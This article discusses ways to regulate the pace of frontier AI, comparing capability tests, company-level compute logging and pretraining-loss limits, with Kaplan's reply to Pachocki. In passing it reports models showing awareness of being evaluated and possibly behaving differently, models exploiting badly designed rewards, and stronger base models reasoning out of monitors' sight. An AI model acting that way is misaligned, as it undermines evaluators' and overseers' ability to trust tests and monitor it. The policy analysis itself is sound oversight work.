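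If regulators test a model's capabilities directly, they don't need to know what those capabilities cost. A law could apply to any model that reaches a given score on a test of, say, hacking skill. But somebody has to build the tests, replace them when models outgrow them, and try hard enough to bring out what a model can do. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. According to 机器之心, Fable 5.2 showed more awareness of being evaluated than the three other Claude models Anthropic compared it with. Regulators also can't test every model, so they would still need a cheaper way to choose which ones to examine.

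Another approach is to regulate companies instead of individual models. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on AI research would have to follow the rules even if each of its final training runs were small. Any plausible spending test would cover OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. But it can miss a small group that copies a dangerous capability cheaply, and companies could avoid it by moving research to partners or labeling it as product work.

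More detailed reporting would make the labels harder to abuse. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip-hours, user, model and purpose of every job. Regulators could then limit the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

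Dean and Larsen concede that basic logs would not stop a company determined to cheat. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%, but would give outsiders an unusually close view of the company's work. A limit on the share of compute also allows more computing as the total grows. If a company's compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, then after about ten months 20% of its compute would exceed 66% of what it had at the start.

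### Pacing by loss or by capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, a measure that depends on neither money nor compute. It is a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is a single number, it doesn't max out the way benchmarks do, and a lab knows it before the riskier stages of training.

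Kaplan answered on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a limit. The first is that it misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures behind his argument, with capability measured by Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
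| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A lab that promised to keep its models' loss above 0.89 could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most.

He also expects labs to distort the number once it limits them. A lab could change the last part of pretraining so that loss looks worse but the finished model is just as good, and customers wouldn't care. Making a model look weaker on tests of finished products would hurt the lab more, because it would have to either damage its product or lie.

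His third objection is that limiting only pretraining could push labs toward smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. He thinks this would be more dangerous, since a model trained intensively for high scores may learn to exploit badly designed rewards. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models, the larger base models had better (lower) misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and four models from one company are too few to settle the question, especially since the best scorer was also the most aware of being tested.

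OpenAI's worry is also reasonable, because a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators with employee-like access would check the results inside each lab. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to such evaluators. Kaplan also supports Amodei's idea that a lab should wait some days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research.

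Because Kaplan's plan doesn't depend on what a model cost to train, it would still work if training became a hundred times cheaper. The scores suggest it wouldn't simply favor Anthropic. A limit of 180 on its index would have allowed Fable 5.2, at 179.4, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at 176.4, but stopped Anthropic's two newest internal models, at 181.8 and 186.3. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic tested its own models in their best configuration and had no score for OpenAI's latest internal model.

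A lab that measures finished models finds out late that one has crossed a limit, when the model is already on its computers and someone could steal or use it. Lab staff also choose how to run the tests, unless the lab's internal evaluators are independent enough to insist on their own methods. And a voluntary limit doesn't bind developers that never agreed to it, including those that publish their weights a few months later.

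In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to close that gap. It would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He considers stopping AI neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He therefore also calls for coordinating with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports. Export controls work by keeping compute scarce and expensive abroad, so they would be much less effective if capable models became cheap to train.
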